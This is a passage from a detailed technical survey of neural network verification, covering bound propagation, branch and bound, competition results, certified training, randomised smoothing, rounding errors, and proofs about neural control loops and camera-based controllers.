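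Other properties were much harder. One about a distant, slow intruder took almost 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and four more networks timed out. Another, about a single network, was never settled. Larger input regions also made proofs much slower, because they leave more signs undecided. For one known input, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, but needed four hours when the limit was 0.1.

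Mixed-integer programming gives the same search to a general optimisation program. It adds a variable a to each undecided neuron, which must be 1 (on) or 0 (off). For a neuron with sum z between −2 and 2 and output r, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 2a, r ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

These constraints force r = z if a = 1 and r = 0 if a = 0. The program then searches for the largest possible y, usually starting by allowing a to be any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then allow r to be as large as (z + 2)/2, which is the straight-line bound again, so the program starts from y ≤ 3 and has to branch on the values of a.

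In the trial by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi was quick when it didn't have to branch and timed out whenever it did. Tighter limits on each z help, because they bring the line closer to ReLU. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses this method for smaller networks, after computing tight limits with the methods described below.

### Pushing shapes through the network

Abstract interpretation replaces the set of values a layer can produce with a simpler shape that contains it, and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. Intervals are the crudest shape. On the small network, they only establish that the pair (z₁, z₂) lies in the square with corners at (±2, ±2). The pairs that actual inputs produce form a diamond with corners at 2 and −2 on each axis, which fills half the square.

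A zonotope can represent this diamond exactly. It describes every value as a weighted sum of shared quantities that each vary between −1 and 1. Here z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ stand for the two inputs, so the connection between the sums is preserved. A ReLU needs a new quantity to account for the error. For z between −2 and 2, the output is z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₃, which covers everything between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. With e₄ for the second neuron, the total is

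y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as before. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools CORA and PyRAT are built on zonotopes, and CORA also shrinks the region of inputs that could still be unsafe, step by step.

Star sets add linear constraints to a description of this kind, so a tool can cut a set in two along the line z₁ = 0 and keep both pieces exact. If it cuts the diamond at both neurons and applies ReLU to each piece, the results all lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two coordinates never sum to more than 2 in that triangle, which proves the property. Each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces, so NNV tries rougher sets first and uses exact ones only if those fail. But exact sets can give every input that breaks a property, while most verifiers return only one.

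### Linear bounds for deep networks

For the small network, one substitution was enough to get from the output back to the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which repeats this substitution through any number of layers. To find an upper limit, CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. It replaces each value that has a positive weight with a line above the neuron's function, and each value that has a negative weight with a line below it. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's z values, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so CROWN can repeat the replacement layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. The final formula is linear, so its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its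 range.

The lines depend on the range of each neuron, so CROWN first bounds every neuron in turn as if it were the output. If a neuron's z lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the upper line for ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this is (z + 2)/2. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the logistic curve, using tangents and chords as the lines. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex had needed hours for some networks of 300 neurons, though it was solving a harder problem.

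**The slopes α.** Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU, so there is a choice of lower lines. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 used only upper lines. But suppose the property were y ≥ x₁, which is also true of the small network. With the same α for both neurons, y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁, and therefore

y − x₁ ≥ (2α − 1)x₁.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right side can be as low as −1, so the answer is "unknown". With α = 1/2, the right side is always 0, which proves the property without splitting.

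In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust these slopes by gradient steps, as training adjusts weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never wrong, and the program can stop at any time. Adjusting the slopes also tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons. A linear program usually takes those ranges as fixed, so the optimised bounds can be tighter than its exact solution. On a graphics processor, the method was about 30 times as fast as basic branch and bound with linear programs.

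**The multipliers β.** Splitting exposed a weakness in bound propagation. Suppose that, in the branch z₁ < 0, the verifier has to show that y + x₂ ≤ 1.5. The first neuron is off, so the upper line for the second gives

y + x₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

Over the whole input box, this has a maximum of 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But z₁ is 2 there, so that point isn't in the branch. Plain bound propagation switches the neuron off but still includes inputs that the split excluded.

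*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the condition with little computation. Inside the branch, −z₁ is positive, so the inequality stays true when β times −z₁ is added to its right side, for any β of at least 0. The limit becomes (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 − β(x₁ + x₂). With β = 1/2, the inputs cancel and the limit is 1, which is enough. Each split neuron gets its own β, and gradient steps tune these together with the slopes. This replaces the linear program that earlier verifiers solved in every branch, and a graphics processor can handle many branches together. Wang and colleagues measured speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programs.

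The multipliers also help detect empty branches, which no input can reach. Suppose the network had a third neuron with z₃ = x₁ − 0.5. The branch with z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 and z₃ ≥ 0 is empty, because the first two conditions add up to 2x₁ < 0 and the third requires x₁ to be at least 0.5. A verifier that ignores these conditions may compute a bound above the limit for this branch and have no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound is then incomplete, even with sound bounds, and they used a linear program to check such cases. With multipliers β, β and 2β, the added terms are −βz₁ − βz₂ + 2βz₃ = −β. Raising β therefore lowers the bound without limit, which shows that the branch is empty.

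### Fewer and better branches

α,β-CROWN combines these slopes and multipliers with branch and bound. It usually picks the next neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would tighten the bound, though some researchers train networks to make this choice. Most recent work tries to reduce the number of branches.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), now part of the tool, uses bounds that the verifier has already computed to discard inputs. The small network shows how effective this can be. Since y ≤ x₁ + 2, any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have x₁ > 0.5, so three quarters of the box can go. In the remaining part, both z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8(z + 0.5). Hence

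y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂ + 1) = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

and the proof needs no splits at all. On a much harder problem, networks that certify the stability of a controller, the tool's developers say that this method cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half. Their figures appear in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

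Cutting planes let a verifier use results from one branch to reduce the work in others. A cut is an extra linear constraint that rules out combinations of neuron states that are impossible or already settled. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off. With the on/off variables from mixed-integer programming, it can then require a₄ − a₉ ≤ 0 everywhere else, because only that combination violates it. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cuts from proved branches in this way and can handle networks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. NeuralSAT, another competition tool, borrows a similar technique from logic solvers. It records combinations that led to a contradiction so that it doesn't try them again.

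In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save time by splitting several neurons at once, since bounds nearly always tighten with each further split. If this proves the branch, the verifier searches backwards for the smallest number of splits that would have sufficed. With optimised slopes, a split occasionally makes a bound worse. In one of the five networks they tested, this happened on more than a quarter of the paths through the search, but the effect was usually brief. Across 500 image problems, the average time fell by 17 to 30%, a useful gain but small compared with those from α and β.

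Branching also works for functions other than ReLU. A smooth curve has no corner to mark the obvious place for a split, so Shi, Jin and colleagues compute good splitting points in advance and store them in a table (*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, 2024). Their method can verify calculations that contain sines or multiplication, including a problem about running an electricity grid within its limits. But even a very short piece of a smooth curve is never exactly straight, so there is no equivalent of the finite list of on/off patterns that makes the search complete for ReLU. The search may therefore be unable to prove a property that holds with no margin.

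### Proofs in parts

Joining networks makes the proofs much harder. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that a small change to any input, not just to inputs near a known one, has little effect on the output. This proof requires two copies of the network, and the search can't be confined to a small region. They succeeded only for small networks. Alberti and colleagues ran three verifiers, with a one-hour limit, on a property of two networks in sequence. One reported that the property was false, and the other two timed out. When they compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier timed out.

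Compositional verification keeps each proof small by having it examine only one part of the system. Usually, one proof shows that a component works if its input satisfies some assumption, and a second shows that whatever supplies the input guarantees that assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies this scheme to systems that contain networks. Suppose that ordinary code doubles the small network's output y and sends the result to a motor that tolerates at most 5. The code is safe if y ≤ 2.5, and the verifier has proved that bound. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses the Vehicle language to connect a verifier's proof about the network with a proof about the rest of the system.

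A proof about a single network can also be split into two parts. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) replaces some neurons with fixed ranges, which leaves a smaller network to verify. One proof shows that the smaller network has the property, and another shows that its possible outputs include those of the original. In the two-neuron network, replacing the second neuron with the range 0 to 2 would be enough to prove y ≤ 4, but not y ≤ 2.5.

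The division depends on finding suitable assumptions, which is the main challenge according to the 2018 paper. In the motor example, an assumption of y ≤ 3 would be easier to prove about the network but too weak to guarantee that the motor is protected. An assumption of y ≤ 1.5 would guarantee this, but the network doesn't satisfy it. Programs can refine some assumptions using failed proofs, but someone still has to state what the whole system must do.

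## What size of network can be proved, and how far a proof can be trusted

The yearly verifier competition is the best public measure of how large a network these methods can handle. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, up from seven tools and 16 benchmarks a year earlier. The benchmarks contain 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gained none for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

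α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0. Vibecheck, whose code a language model wrote, came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. No other tool reached 1,150. The winner settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%.

That figure depends on which problems were in the benchmarks, so it is not the chance that a verifier will settle a new property of a new network. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, the text benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, settled 46% of all the problems without branching. But several of the image benchmarks were harder because their proposers had removed the problems that basic bounds could prove.

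### Size and difficulty

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, as a selection of the benchmarks shows.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |
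| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has the most parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties let only one pixel change, which fixes the signs of most neurons and leaves the verifier few neurons to split into cases. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs.

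The vision transformers are hundreds of times smaller than the largest lattice, but the winner failed on 77 of their 200 problems. A transformer, the design behind most language models, contains a step called attention, which multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes them through exponentials. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had made the networks easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one type of calculation with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of their small test pictures correctly.

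Tools for verifying small networks have improved greatly. Reluplex needed hours or days for some ACAS Xu properties and left one of them unsettled. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though on much faster hardware.

The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest of these to driving. Its three networks recognise German road signs, two of them with more than 95% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. No tool proved any of the benchmark's properties, and all 36 of the winner's results on it were counterexamples.

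### Attempts on language models

Deployed language models have billions of parameters, and no benchmark in the main track requires a proof about one. SafeNLP is the closest, but its proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about the full GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each proof shows that the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same throughout a small region around one input. Bounding the scores of all 50,257 possible tokens directly would take too much computation, so the method checks 20 leading candidates directly and uses a cruder limit, based on how fast any score can change, for the rest. In one test on 50 samples, 25 passed the direct check but failed overall only because the cruder limit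 was too loose.

Even a successful proof of this kind covers only one token after one prompt. People who worry about a chatbot usually want to know how it responds to every rewording of a harmful request, and those rewordings don't all lie in a small region around the original. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) points out that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of tokens and of changes that preserve meaning. It still predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Someone would still have to write those properties, and defining them for sentences raises the same problem as defining a pedestrian in pixels.

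Another approach is to change the model until part of it is simple enough to prove. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model of GPT-2's size and replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and states that the result does not verify the unmodified GPT-2. Other groups are working on the verifiers. NeuralSAT's developers have begun a project called ZonoGPT on shapes suited to large GPT models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data* (2026) adopts techniques that language model developers use to spread one network over several processors.

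### Training a network so that it can be proved

Certified training, unlike ordinary training, aims to make the network easier to verify. For each training picture, the program propagates the box of all allowed changes through the network as intervals, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every label. It then assumes the worst combination, with the correct label at its lowest score and all the others at their highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that case.

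Suppose a network has one input x, and the correct label leads the runner-up by ReLU(10x) − ReLU(9x). For x between 0.9 and 1.1, this lead equals x, so the answer never changes. But interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 9 and 11 and the second between 8.1 and 9.9, so it can only prove that the lead is at least −0.9. A network that computes the lead as ReLU(x) gives the same answers, and interval arithmetic proves that its lead is at least 0.9. Interval training pushes the weights towards this second form.

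Interval training also lowers accuracy, probably because it penalises the large, nearly cancelling terms that networks use to make fine distinctions. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers by combining interval training with training on attacked pictures. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

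| Pictures and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

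CIFAR-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. The normal network trained for changes of 8/255, or eight brightness steps, classifies 57.19% correctly and has a proof for 35.49%. Even if a faster verifier turned all 134 timeouts into proofs, certified accuracy would rise only to 36.83%. The verifier found a counterexample for each of the other pictures that the network classifies correctly but without a proof, so the weakness lies in the network.

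At 2/255 the verifier is a more serious limit. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but 1,433 of its attempts timed out, so the true share of robust pictures could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the normal network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so these results don't establish which of the two is more robust. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. Kaulen selected 60 problems from them for the competition, and the winner settled 38.

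### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no information about a network's weights, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method, which turns a network f into a smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer.

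Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent answer and p₂ that of the second. No change to the picture shorter than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. People often replace p₂ with the most it could be, 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

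The simplified formula comes from the worst possible network, in which f gives the leading answer on the picture's side of a flat boundary and another answer on the far side. If the boundary is at distance t from the picture, a noisy copy lands on the near side with probability Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p₁ gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which is R. Moving the picture that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. For any network with the same p₁, the leading answer stays ahead after any shorter move.

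The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p₁ exactly. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same answer. If p₁ were 0.9931, this would still happen in about one in a thousand such tests. So we can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. Ten thousand unanimous answers would raise the radius only to 0.80. At this confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

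A radius of 0.62 is also small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows each to change by about 0.4 of a brightness step. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a product that runs f once per picture gets no protection from it. A car would have to classify many noisy copies of every camera frame, and with few copies the vote could be wrong.

### Errors in the verifiers

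Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, two from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, since running the network exposes it. A false proof is much worse because nothing prompts the user to look again.

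The penalties changed the ranking. NeuralSAT got 86 of its incorrect results on safeNLP, which reduced its score there to zero. If those 86 answers had been "unknown", it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT in third place.

The organisers treat a claimed proof as false only if a tool returns a valid counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks because nobody refuted any of them. But the proposers of this benchmark had removed nearly every picture on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Because ACT gave incorrect results on other benchmarks, its extra proofs need independent confirmation.

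SoundnessBench, also from the α,β-CROWN team, is meant to catch false proofs. It contains 60 problems, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual attack methods struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT seven. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track was on this benchmark. CORA found no counterexamples but had no incorrect results either.

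Proof certificates would reduce the need to trust the verifier. A certificate records enough of a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check it. For the proof that y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron network, it would list the three branches and the multipliers that prove the bound in each one. Where the first neuron is off, for example, the bound is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, and adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 to half of −x₂ ≤ 1 shows that this is at most 2. The checking program confirms that the branches cover every case and repeats the sums with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the branches or found the multipliers.

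Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing such certificates. The competition doesn't require them yet, although its organisers call this a longer-term goal. The main drawback is that a certificate grows with the number of branches.

### Rounding

A correct proof can still fail to hold for the network as it runs on a device, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the logistic function. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises with x. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The program's output therefore falls, even though a proof in exact arithmetic that the function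 never decreases would be correct.

An attacker could use rounding to build a hidden switch between two behaviours into a network. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 16,777,216 to 1 and then subtracting it therefore gives 0 on the device, but 1 in a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues cite research in which rounding errors were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

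It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into the C programming language and re-ran the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. For all but two of the properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This suggests that rounding rarely matters in ordinary cases, although the test covered only counterexamples and small networks. A proof with a comfortable margin should also survive small errors better than one that barely holds.

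Verifiers round too, so their bounds can be slightly wrong even for a network computed in exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool accounts for this. They made the claim without qualification in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026 they limited it to ordinary processors. Their 2026 entry ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's competition proofs.

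Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input has to meet its condition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property, any tool that claimed a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against any other tool's proof.

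For instance, the two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 2. Under the new rule, a tool that proved this property would earn points, but so would a tool that offered x₁ = 0.99998 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, even though y is 1.99996 there. The rule protects correct proofs, but it can still reward contradictory answers.

### Proofs about the code that runs

Verifiers for ordinary software can reason about rounding exactly, because they work on the program itself. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well these verifiers handle neural networks. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half of the programs meet their specification.

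The researchers needed to know the correct answer for each program in advance. For functions with one input, they tried every possible 32-bit number. There are only about 4.3 billion of these, so testing them all amounts to a proof. With two inputs, there would be about 18 billion billion combinations.

Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes per program. On average, they were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no answer on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 errors that didn't exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, had 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

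The tools did best on single layers, where they were right 42% of the time on average. On control networks from the 2022 verifier competition, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, the average fell to 3%, and seven of the eight tools solved none. Giving CBMC and Pinaka the code for mathematical functions such as the exponential removed most of their false alarms on programs that use those functions, but the two tools solved hardly any more programs.

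Testing against known answers also exposed an old bug in ESBMC. On the new benchmark, the 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers, which the researchers traced to a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed until they released their first benchmark. The 2024 version gave none. Progress since then has been uneven, with 231 correct and ten wrong answers in 2025, then 114 correct and none wrong in 2026. Manino and colleagues now plan to adapt branch-and-bound and linear bounds, which work for exact numbers, to rounded arithmetic.

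## Proofs about whole control loops, and rules enforced while the system runs

A proof about a network covers a single calculation, but a controller calculates repeatedly, and each output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. For example, one ACAS Xu property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy this property at every moment, yet the drone would still fly more or less straight at the intruder. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, nobody could prove the whole system free of collisions from every starting position because the networks were too complex.

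Feedback can also make mistakes harmless. If a network steers a car slightly too far left, the next reading shows the car left of centre and the network can steer back. But the mistake may put the car in a situation unlike any in the training data, where the next mistake is larger.

### Following a set of states around the loop

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could reach from a given set of starting states. A state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the physical situation. At each step, the program bounds the network's output over the current set, using methods like those for single networks. It then applies the equations of motion to get a new set that contains every possible next state. If the new set contains no unsafe state, the program repeats the process from that set.

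Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x between −1 and 1, and a network moves it sideways by u = −x/2 at each step. The new position is x + u = x/2, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A program that uses plain intervals records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to x gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The upper end represents a car that is 1 metre to the right and moves another half metre right. The network never moves the car this way, but the program starts the next step from the wider range. The range grows by half at each step and reaches ±57.7 metres after ten steps.

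As in a single network, linear bounds solve this. If they show that u is always within 0.05 of −x/2, the new distance from the centre is at most half the old limit plus 0.05. The limit on the distance falls from 1 to 0.55, then to 0.325, and approaches 0.1. The first step is enough to prove that every car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is still within 1 metre after any number of steps, because the same argument applies again at each step.

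Real systems have several state variables and nonlinear equations of motion, so some over-estimate remains at every step. Tools reduce it by splitting the starting set, as in branch and bound, or by also working backwards from the unsafe states. Some researchers instead train a second network to serve as a certificate that the system stays safe for all time.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

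The yearly comparison ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and they take at most 12 numbers as input. The table gives some results, with running times. A dash means the report lists no result.

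| Problem | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
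| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | proved for fewer starts | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided |

The benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. By my count, at least one tool fully settled 21 of them, proving 14 and refuting seven. For the pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume.

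Nobody solved the original docking problem. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set of states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set also leaves very little room for over-estimates, because at its nearest corner the fastest permitted start is less than 0.01 m/s below the limit. JuliaReach found a proof when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

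The collision-avoidance benchmark shows that safety can depend on factors outside the network, such as how the pilot responds. It uses a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that gives a pilot instructions to climb or descend. In one problem, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards the intruder's height. With the same networks, the tools proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

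The result can also depend on how a tool models timing. Most of these controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their output in between, but immrax models the network as responding continuously. Under that assumption, it disproved a property in a pendulum problem that the other three tools had proved.

These proofs cover only a few seconds, from small sets of starting states. In the cruise-control problem, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. Training on whole sets of states may help, since it made the controller of the obstacle-avoiding robot far easier to verify.

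### An aircraft that steers by camera

All of these controllers receive the state as a short list of numbers. If a controller uses a camera, the analysis must also account for which pictures each state can produce, and there is no formula for that.

Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues studied a small taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has a camera on its right wing. A network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. For the verification, they replaced the camera with a network that generates pictures.

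The researchers collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and used them to train a generator. This network takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers and produces a plausible picture. The extra numbers account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications, which included shrinking the original 200 by 360 colour pictures and training a smaller network to imitate the first generator, which was too complex for the verifier.

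The analysis divides all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that could result from any state in the cell and any generated picture. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft could enter next. Because the number of cells is finite, a program can work backwards from the cells off the runway and mark every cell that might lead to them. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

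The proof succeeded for every position on the runway when the heading error was reasonably small. In most of the undecided cells, the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. A second analysis showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold only for pictures that the generator can make. Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one, because an exact match was unlikely. The proof may therefore not cover any picture from the simulator, let alone a real photograph. The training pictures also came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because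 extreme values produced flawed pictures, but this also reduced the set of pictures that the proof covers.

Geometry can replace the learned generator if the scene is simple. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses a ReLU network to model part of how a camera forms an image, with weights calculated from the camera's parameters. This removes the doubt about what a generator has learned, but realistic scenes may not fit the piecewise linear formulas the method requires.

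### Better pictures and harder proofs

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the generator's extra inputs a physical meaning, such as the lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In their main test, a simulated car must use 32-by-32-pixel images to brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

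An earlier method, using an older greyscale image generator, had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell. They proved 6,536 safe and found that the other 3,464 each contain a starting state that leads to a crash. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Working backwards from the unsafe states was crucial, as it settled 3,774 cells.

Most of the crashes would happen with any controller. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and the starting distance is never more than 60 metres. By this arithmetic, no controller could stop the car in time from about 31.5% of the starting states, and the refuted cells make up 34.6%.

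For colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator and have so far settled just over 80% of the cells. They also had to replace the network that estimates distance, because the original uses attention. In ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells with the simpler replacement but only ten with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, though, with an average error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 for the replacement.

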